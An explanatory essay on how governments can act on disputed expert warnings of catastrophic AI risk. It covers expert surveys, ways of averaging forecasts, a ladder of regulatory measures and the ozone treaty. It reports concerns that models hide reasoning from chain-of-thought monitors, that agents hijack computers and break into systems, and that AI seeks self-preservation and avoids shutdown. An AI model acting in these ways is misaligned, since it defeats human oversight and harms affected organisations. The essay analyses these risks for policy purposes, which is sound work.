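# How States Act on Contested Expert Warnings of Catastrophic AI Risk

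## What the warnings say and what counts as coercive action

Since 2023, people who build artificial intelligence have warned more and more often that it could kill very large numbers of people or that humans could lose control of it. Other experts think the danger is unproven or overstated. A government may have to respond before the two sides agree, if they ever do, and the measures that might reduce the danger are expensive and bind people who object to them. States have faced this problem before, over the ozone layer, fallout from nuclear tests, a feared influenza epidemic in 1976, and the weapons that American and British intelligence attributed to Iraq in 2003.

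A *contested warning* is a warning of serious harm that some qualified experts endorse and others reject. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths, the collapse of social order or, at the extreme, human extinction. Most such warnings about AI concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which in 2026 come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

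### Who warns, and of what

Worries about AI's risk to humanity predate the AI industry. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) traces them to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and to Norbert Wiener, who warned within the decade that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives. The best-known modern warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, as well as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who ran OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The sentence doesn't propose what governments should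 do, which probably made it easier to sign.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is more concrete. It was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. The signatories wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

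Three dangers recur in these statements and the ones that followed in September. The easiest to picture is misuse, in which a person uses a model to attack computer networks or make a weapon. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.

*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. It can happen without anyone using AI for a crime. The fullest account of how it could happen is *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers make a model by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and nobody can fully describe the result. They reward good behaviour in training, then rely on the model to behave well in situations that training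 did not cover. Pachocki wrote that no satisfactory theory predicts when this will work, so developers monitor the model. OpenAI's main method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Training rewards the answer but does not grade this reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

Pachocki says this method is becoming less effective. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He concluded that no lab had solved the problem well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is perhaps the most useful of the warnings for a government, because an outsider with access could check whether monitoring is getting worse.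 But Pachocki's essay gives no figures for the decline, and it relies on OpenAI's own evaluations.

The remaining danger is that AI speeds up its own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. This does no harm in itself, but it would leave less time to deal with misuse and loss of control. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's figure that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into the company's codebase. It also reported the company's survey of 130 employees in March, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Neither number measures progress directly, since more code need not mean better models and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

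The warnings became much blunter two days after Pachocki's essay. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (alignment is the work of getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards). Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive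 pressure, rather than fake. Under that pressure, researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

These posts are evidence that some well-placed people are frightened. But Hubinger showed no calculation behind the 10%, and three colleagues at one company are a poor sample of a field that researchers have surveyed properly.

The last of the September statements was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He gave two reasons for slowing down, the acceleration since the summer and incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. He treated the worst of these incidents as what one may call a *warning shot*, an event that makes a future catastrophe credible without being one. He thought a group of AI agents that was just as badly behaved but more capable might take over the internet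 within 6 to 12 months through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster but not a catastrophe in the sense of millions of deaths, and Amodei argues that the damage would grow from there.

Not everyone who warns of catastrophic AI risk is asking for a halt. Amodei dismissed the pause proposals of 2023, arguing that models were then too weak to learn much from. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he asked for legislation to limit the speed of AI development but still called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

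### Objections to the warnings

Many critics say the danger is speculative. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), wrote for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch that executives who talk of the end of civilisation rely more on *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. A Fortune reporter (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Some who take the warnings seriously partly agree. The Axios article called it reckless to ignore the insiders, but described their warnings as vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), said that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. The objection applies more to Hubinger's percentage than to Pachocki's claim about monitoring, which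 can at least be tested.

Another charge is that the warnings serve the companies that issue them. Kayser-Bril compared AI firms with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and settled on asking for more research. On this view, AI executives play up a future harm, rather than playing down a present one as tobacco executives did, so that present harms look small and only the makers of the technology seem fit to manage the future one. Rod Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and "frontier" a word that "functions like a moat". The companies have money at stake, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

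Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation (*Scoop*, 2026). That rules out this motive for him, but not for Amodei, who runs the company. The charge of self-interest has two versions. In one, the companies want strict rules because rules keep rivals out. In the other, they warn in public but fight the rules in private. As evidence of the second, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Such evidence counts against the first version, at least for the same company and the same rule. Neither version settles whether the warning is true, since a person with an interest in a claim can still be right about it.

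Kayser-Bril is more concerned about harms that already exist, such as discrimination, information pollution and deepfakes. He wrote that official American and European papers from 2016 and 2021 did not include the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, adopted the language of extinction and almost immediately praised the companies' voluntary rules. Some months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence suggests that the talk of extinction may have led to that push, but does not prove it, because other lobbying could also explain it.

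The most influential objection in Washington is about China, and it can be made even if the danger is large. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on 8 September that the US cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and added that if China pulled ahead nothing else would matter, Axios reported. Eight days later he was open to discussing shared risks with Beijing, according to Maria Curi and Marc Caputo's *Scoop* (2026). Matt Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) reported that by 20 September the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. In October Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but granted that safe development and more cooperation were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). The resulting dialogue covers testing practices and serious incidents but includes no commitment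 to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Bessent's argument rests on a prediction about what China would do, and it would be much weaker if each side could check that the other had slowed too, which is usually called *verification*.

### The ladder of measures

*Coercive action* is any state measure that binds others against their will and burdens them or the state. Such measures vary widely, and much of the confusion in public debate arises because people mean different ones when they say that government should "act".

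| Measure | Example | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | A California law of 2025, SB 53, obliges frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state | Developers, in staff time and awkward disclosures |
| Testing duty | The EU's AI Act obliges makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks | Developers, in money and delay |
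| Licence | No US company may run a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Applicants, who pay before they earn anything, and newcomers above all |
| Order to withdraw a product | In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month | The developer and every customer who relied on the product |
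| Export control | Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China | Chipmakers, who lose sales, and foreign buyers |
| Treaty with sanctions | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts members' trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it | Producers, and states that refuse to join |
| Sabotage or armed force | Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 | People at the target, the attacker's own forces, and anyone whom retaliation reaches |

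The measures run roughly from the lowest, which are easy to reverse, to the highest, which nobody can reverse. This is not a ranking by cost, since an export control can cost far more than a licence. The lower measures also supply information that the higher ones need, because a regulator without incident reports or test results will struggle to decide which model to withdraw. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models shows that governments will target named AI products. The attack on Osirak was *preventive force*, which is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. *Pre-emptive force* responds to an attack that a state thinks is imminent, and is much easier to defend in law.

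The table omits the people harmed when a measure delays a useful technology that would have helped them, because nobody can identify them individually. Amodei used his own father as an example, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The public demands sit lower on this ladder than the language of extinction might suggest. The 2023 sentence is not on it, and the July signatories asked only for tools that a later measure could use. Pachocki went further, calling for widely mandated safety bars enforced by auditors, agencies or international bodies. That is a testing duty, and it becomes something like a licence if a developer that misses the bar has to stop. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had already called in June for mandatory tests and a legal power to block dangerous deployments. The US–China dialogue does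 not bind any company, so it falls below the lowest rung.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A state can act on a warning that proves wrong (a *false alarm*) or fail to act on one that proves right (a *missed warning*). For a given quality of evidence, a state that tries harder to avoid one of these errors will make the other more often.

Suppose that a government receives 100 warnings, of which 20 are true. Its advisers rate the evidence as strong for 12 of the true warnings and 8 of the false ones, as moderate for 6 true and 24 false, and as weak for the rest. If the government acts only on strong evidence, it gets 8 false alarms and misses 8 true warnings. If it also acts on moderate evidence, it misses only 2 but gets 32 false alarms. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the advisers have to get better at telling true warnings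 from false ones. Choosing a less burdensome measure reduces the harm from each false alarm but not the number of false alarms.

Whether it is worse to act needlessly or to fail to act depends on the measure taken as well as on the danger. It would be strange to demand as much evidence for a reporting duty, which wastes some staff time if it proves needless, as for a war, which kills people.

With AI, it may be hard to tell afterwards which error occurred. Even if Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10% is exactly right, humanity will most likely survive the decade, so survival would not refute him. It also would not refute him if governments had acted in the meantime, because a danger they averted can look the same as one that never existed. A warning about an existing fact is easier to judge. Inspectors could check whether Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons in 2003.

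States have acted on warnings that proved true and on warnings that proved false, and they have taken little or no action on both kinds. Governments restricted the chemicals that destroy ozone, and later science confirmed the danger. The US vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu in 1976, and no epidemic came. Most governments did little about smoking for years after the cigarette makers' meeting of 1953, and millions died. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued to stop it because they feared it would create a black hole. They failed, and the collider has run without harm. The comparison that follows deliberately includes cases of all four kinds. It can show how a state came to act well or badly, but not how often such outcomes occur. If half of the chosen warnings turned out to be false, that would reflect the choice of cases and would not be evidence about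 the odds that the warnings about AI are false.

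## Finding out what the experts disagree about

A government that wants to know how divided the experts are will usually come across signatures and quotations first, but neither shows how common a view is. The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* outnumber the respondents to many surveys, but the letter doesn't show how many of their colleagues read it and declined to sign. Individual estimates are even harder to use, because people attach them to different events. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade alongside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% and gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One person could consistently hold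 all three views if they thought regulation or a slowdown likely enough.

### What surveys of AI researchers measure

The most quoted estimate of the risk comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals, about 15% of those it invited. It asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.

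Another randomly chosen group of respondents answered a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%. An event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it, so the higher median was probably due to the wording. It seems that many respondents had no settled estimate and came up with one when asked.

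Critics object to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the question's framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had made people underrate the survey's methods. The critics are right that wording matters, as the two medians show. But a government that wants to know how likely researchers think extinction is will have to ask them.

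For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024. They deliberately did not ask for probabilities, which they think hide the uncertainty and variety of researchers' views. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer, and the team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

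This 3% is consistent with the 5% from AI Impacts, because it is the share of researchers who rank extinction as their main worry, while the 5% is a median estimate of its probability. If 100 researchers all thought that AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and was almost certain to help criminals, 97 of them might name crime as their main worry and three might name extinction. The median estimate would then be 5%, and the share most worried about extinction would be 3%. A minister would be wrong to read the 3% as the probability of extinction or as the share of researchers who think extinction is possible.

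The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%, and "disempowerment" another with 1.0%. Together the three come to 8.4% at most, since one answer could go into up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it took subjective judgement and that the 3% isn't the full story. The survey is good evidence that in mid-2024 most researchers had something else at the top of their minds, which might help a government decide what to deal with first, but it is hardly evidence that the risk is small. O'Donovan and colleagues overstate what the figure shows when they call it a corrective to the focus on speculative risks.

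Experts disagree about how fast AI should be developed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked when humanity should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. Of those who answered, 23% said as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported an autumn 2026 survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

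These figures come from two different questions, so they don't establish a rising trend. Someone who wants AI to outdo the best scientists eventually, but not soon, may be happy with the present speed of development. "Slowing or stopping" combines a modest policy with a drastic one, and many people would support a slowdown only if other countries joined it. Before relying on the newest figure, a government should find out who was sampled, the response rate and the exact answer options.

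Field mainly wanted to know why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded, about 10%, rated nine statements. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, but a count of believers and sceptics would miss this overlap. Overall, the answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it goes wrong, while others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

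### Interviews, and the views of officials

Questionnaires often show that people disagree without showing where their reasoning diverges. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They asked whether AI would automate AI research, what the obstacles were, what evidence would change each researcher's mind, and what companies and governments should do. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

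That share is little evidence of what the field as a whole thinks, because the interviewers found seven participants by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They don't claim to have found a consensus. The interviews are much more useful for showing where views diverge. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path from today's coding tools to automated research, while academics more often thought this would take a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Events can settle this sort of disagreement, and several participants said they were watching the length of the tasks that AI can complete on its own.

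Participants agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. They split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the risk people are worried about. Some sceptics of red lines preferred mandatory reporting.

Officials' opinions also matter for state action, even where officials know less about the technology. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners and experts, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The respondents' median estimate of the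 probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%.

Such results are easily garbled, even in the think tank's own publicity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. But in the full report, 33% is the median probability, so half of the respondents put the chance at about a third or higher. Someone briefing a minister could easily repeat the wrong claim.

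Respondents were much less worried about mass death. The survey defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, and only 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause one by 2050. The median estimate is therefore below 5%, even though 2050 is much further away than ten years. Apparently most of these practitioners think that AI could well escape human control without killing millions. Their answers would not have shown this if the survey had treated "loss of control" and catastrophe as the same thing.

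The foreword to the report says the sample size was meant to keep the group from leaning too far either way. But a larger sample only reduces chance error, so inviting more officials doesn't help if worried officials are more likely to answer. Answers from this group are still rare. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the survey, pointed out that the group had been very difficult to reach before. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's break-ins by AI models, so the answers may already be out of date.

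The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts what AI and its governance would look like by 2035. They disagreed about almost everything except how institutions would handle AI. More than 80% expected fragmented governance, and only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up. A government could act on that agreement, for instance by hiring people who can test models, without first deciding who is right about the risk of extinction.

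### Turning many answers into one number

Suppose four experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their arithmetic mean is 15.3%. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 5.5%. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together, is 2.7%. An official who wanted to make the risk look large or small could do so by choosing among these methods, without making an arithmetic error.

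The methods react differently when the panel changes:

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| The lowest answer falls to 0.001% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| The highest answer rises to 90% | 25.3% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| Two more people join and say 50% | 26.9% | 30% | 7.1% |

The arithmetic mean is right if the government thinks that one of the four experts is correct and has no idea which. It is also the number to multiply by the size of the harm when calculating an expected loss. Its weakness is that the highest answer dominates it, so one alarmed expert can raise it a lot, while a sceptic who goes from "very unlikely" to "practically impossible" barely changes it.

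The median is attractive when some experts have an interest in the outcome, because no single expert can move it far by exaggerating. But whoever picks the panel can raise it from 5.5% to 30% by adding two members. The original median of 5.5% also doesn't match what any of the four experts believes.

The argument for the geometric mean is that small probabilities should be compared by ratio. Going from 0.1% to 1% is as big a change of mind as going from 1% to 10%, but it barely changes the arithmetic mean. However, one expert who says "practically impossible" can bring the geometric mean close to zero, and an answer of exactly 0% makes it zero whatever the others think. The method is also inconsistent, since it gives a 2.7% chance of catastrophe and an 81.7% chance of *no* catastrophe, which don't add up to 100%. Forecasters often avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the odds (the chance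 that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which gives 3.2% here.

For most purposes a government would do better to look at all four answers. A panel on which everyone says 5% and a panel split between 0.1% and 50% can have similar medians, but somebody on the second panel is badly wrong, and it may be worth paying to find out who. A government can't use any method of averaging to decide how high the number has to be before action is worthwhile.

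### What structured debate can separate

A single survey question about the probability of catastrophe doesn't show what experts disagree about. Experts who give different probabilities may disagree about a fact, such as whether AI can come up with good research ideas, or they may agree about where AI is heading but disagree about when it will get there. Experts who give the same probability may still want different policies, because they value the benefits of AI differently or disagree about whether the developer must prove a model is safe or the state must prove it isn't.

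The simplest remedy is to ask about each part separately. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. Since most respondents put the chance of catastrophe below 5%, some of them must find even a small chance too high. How much risk to accept is a judgement about values, and better evidence about AI might not change it.

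Conditional questions do something similar for timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and if it progressed slowly. They predicted that losses from cybercrime by 2031 would be about 52% higher in the rapid case. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree on that figure, and a government can then plan for both speeds.

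The institute has also tried to get people to persuade each other. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast alone and then argued in teams. About half were specialists, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Months of argument, with money at stake, did little to close the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters on the risk of extinction caused by AI by 2100. The AI specialists finished with a median forecast of 3% and the superforecasters with 0.38%.

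The participants may not have argued about the right things, so in 2023 the institute organised an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would bring them closer. It chose 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind, and especially for ones whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

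The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group ended with a median forecast of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. A government that waits for such an answer may therefore find that the experts still disagree.

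The two groups came much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and about extinction in particular, though the new question changed both at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. Some of the remaining disagreement looks like a dispute over the burden of proof. People who start from humanity's long record of surviving new technologies will want strong evidence before raising their estimate much above zero, while those who think of AI as a new and more capable species will want strong evidence that it is safe.

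Events seem to have changed forecasters' views more than argument did, at least on the speed of progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. By spring 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success, by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The superforecasters, who had expected slower progress than the specialists in 2022, now expected faster progress than the experts. However, the panels and questions were different, and forecasters can expect fast progress without expecting a high risk of extinction.

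Nobody seems to have tried to find out where American and Chinese experts disagree, the divide that matters most in Washington. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying experts from both countries on what the risks are and how to deal with them. It predicts many contradictory answers but perhaps some unexpected agreement between the two groups. The University College London survey was only in English, and 8% of the respondents who named a country worked in China.

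### How the measurements go wrong

*Self-selection* means that people with strong views are more likely to answer a survey. If one researcher in ten is very worried, and the worried are three times as likely to respond as the rest, they will make up a quarter of the respondents. The surveys of researchers had response rates between 5% and 15%, which are too low to rule this out. Sceptics might also be overrepresented, if they are keen to tell campaigners that they are wrong. A government can look for self-selection by comparing people who answered at once with those who needed several reminders, who are probably more like those who never answered. It could also pay a small random sample well enough that nearly all of them respond, which would probably teach it more than surveying another 4,000 volunteers.

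*Shared sources* make a group look larger than it is. Ten experts who have all read the same forecast may be passing on one opinion, as the two extra members did in the table. Their answers would then cluster by employer or social circle. The 25 researchers interviewed generally said that their colleagues held similar views, which may be a sign of this. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Those models learned from overlapping text, so their answers amount to far fewer than 241 independent judgements.

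*Paid interests* should show up as differences between employers, but those differences are hard to interpret. The company researchers in the interviews saw a clearer path to automated research than the academics did. Sceptical participants said that companies exaggerate to please investors. Others said that academics risk looking like cranks, or losing funding, if they discuss an intelligence explosion. The difference could also arise because the company researchers have seen unreleased models. A comparison of views on existential risk itself is more useful. Karanam reports that about the same share of people in industry and in universities named it as their chief worry, whereas one would expect a larger share in industry if it were mainly a sales pitch. But most industry researchers don't work at frontier companies, and in 2024 those companies weren't yet preparing to sell shares.

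Field attributes part of the scepticism to *unfamiliarity with the arguments*. Among his respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek some of the same things, such as its own survival. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. The correlation was −0.30, which means that familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. Some of that may come from the safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship on AI safety. They know the term because they were worried enough to work on AI safety. The most worried respondents, meanwhile, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

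Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, three warning about AI or other technologies and one a neutral news article. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent far longer on the arguments and their final estimate was still 0.12%. A survey could test for ignorance by asking respondents to state the best argument against their own view before they give a number. If those who do this well are as divided as the rest, more briefings will not bring them closer to agreement.

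## Writing an assessment that opposing sides accept

Experts who continue to disagree about their forecasts can sometimes still sign the same document, if it covers only what they agree on and exactly where they disagree. Writing such documents is the job of an *assessment body*, a standing group of experts that reports to governments on what experts agree on, what they dispute and why.

The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes its procedure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. One cycle takes six to seven years. A government that has approved a summary will find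 it awkward to dismiss later, which is probably the best reason to tolerate a procedure that is slow and gives every reluctant government a chance to weaken the wording.

An assessment body also has to decide how to handle disagreement among its members. If it insists on unanimity, the text can say only what the most reluctant member will accept. It can print the minority's view in a footnote, but then readers can't tell which side has the better evidence. The IPCC's authors use *confidence levels* to rate how well the evidence supports a judgement, and keep these separate from the probability of the event. An expert might call a flood unlikely with high confidence because the records go back centuries, or unlikely with low confidence because hardly anyone has studied the risk, and a minister should be more wary in the second case.

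### The ozone treaty, 1974 to 1990

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents, could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer reaches the ground. The chemistry was plausible, but nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

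The US acted fairly quickly where doing so cost little. Many consumers voluntarily gave up CFC sprays, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from all but essential aerosols. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. The European Community settled for a 30% cut in aerosol use and a limit on production capacity, which had little effect because its factories already had spare capacity. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health, but maintained that no such evidence existed. In 1980 American producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose further rules.

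For a while the new estimates seemed to favour the industry. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost. It lowered that estimate to 5 to 9% in 1982 and to 2 to 4% in 1984. In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna signed a convention that committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. The US and its allies had asked for the aerosol ban they already had, while the European Community wanted its existing limit on production capacity. The governments agreed to keep negotiating, with the aim of a binding protocol by 1987.

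Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted anything like this. Some scientists blamed chlorine, others solar activity or a change in the winds.

The negotiators relied mainly on a different document, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which came out in early 1986. About 150 scientists from 11 countries wrote it, with Robert Watson of NASA coordinating. Three US agencies, two UN bodies, the European Commission and the West German research ministry sponsored it, so neither camp could easily dismiss it as the other's work. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* reported that atmospheric levels of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in ten years, and that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually destroy about 9% of the world's ozone. It said little about the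 Antarctic hole. In April 1987 modellers met in Würzburg to compare their results for the same emissions. All their models showed ozone loss, though the amounts differed.

By then the industry had changed its position. In September 1986 the Alliance accepted that some international limit on the growth of CFCs was reasonable, and DuPont publicly supported one too, though neither was asking for deep cuts.

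The US opened the negotiations by proposing a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, while the Community wanted little more than the freeze. They settled roughly in the middle. Under the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the Community signed on 16 September 1987, industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from 1993 and 50% below it from 1998. They also had to freeze their consumption of three halons, which are gases used to fight fires. Developing countries got ten extra years. The 50% figure came from bargaining rather than a scientific calculation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that stopping the concentration of CFCs from rising would require a cut of about 85%, so the first version of the treaty was too weak for its purpose.

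Members also agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and, in later steps, to stop selling CFCs to them and to refuse their products that contained CFCs. Otherwise a country could have stayed out and taken over the markets that members were giving up. These rules gave a country that wanted to import CFCs or export refrigerators a reason to join, whether or not it accepted the science.

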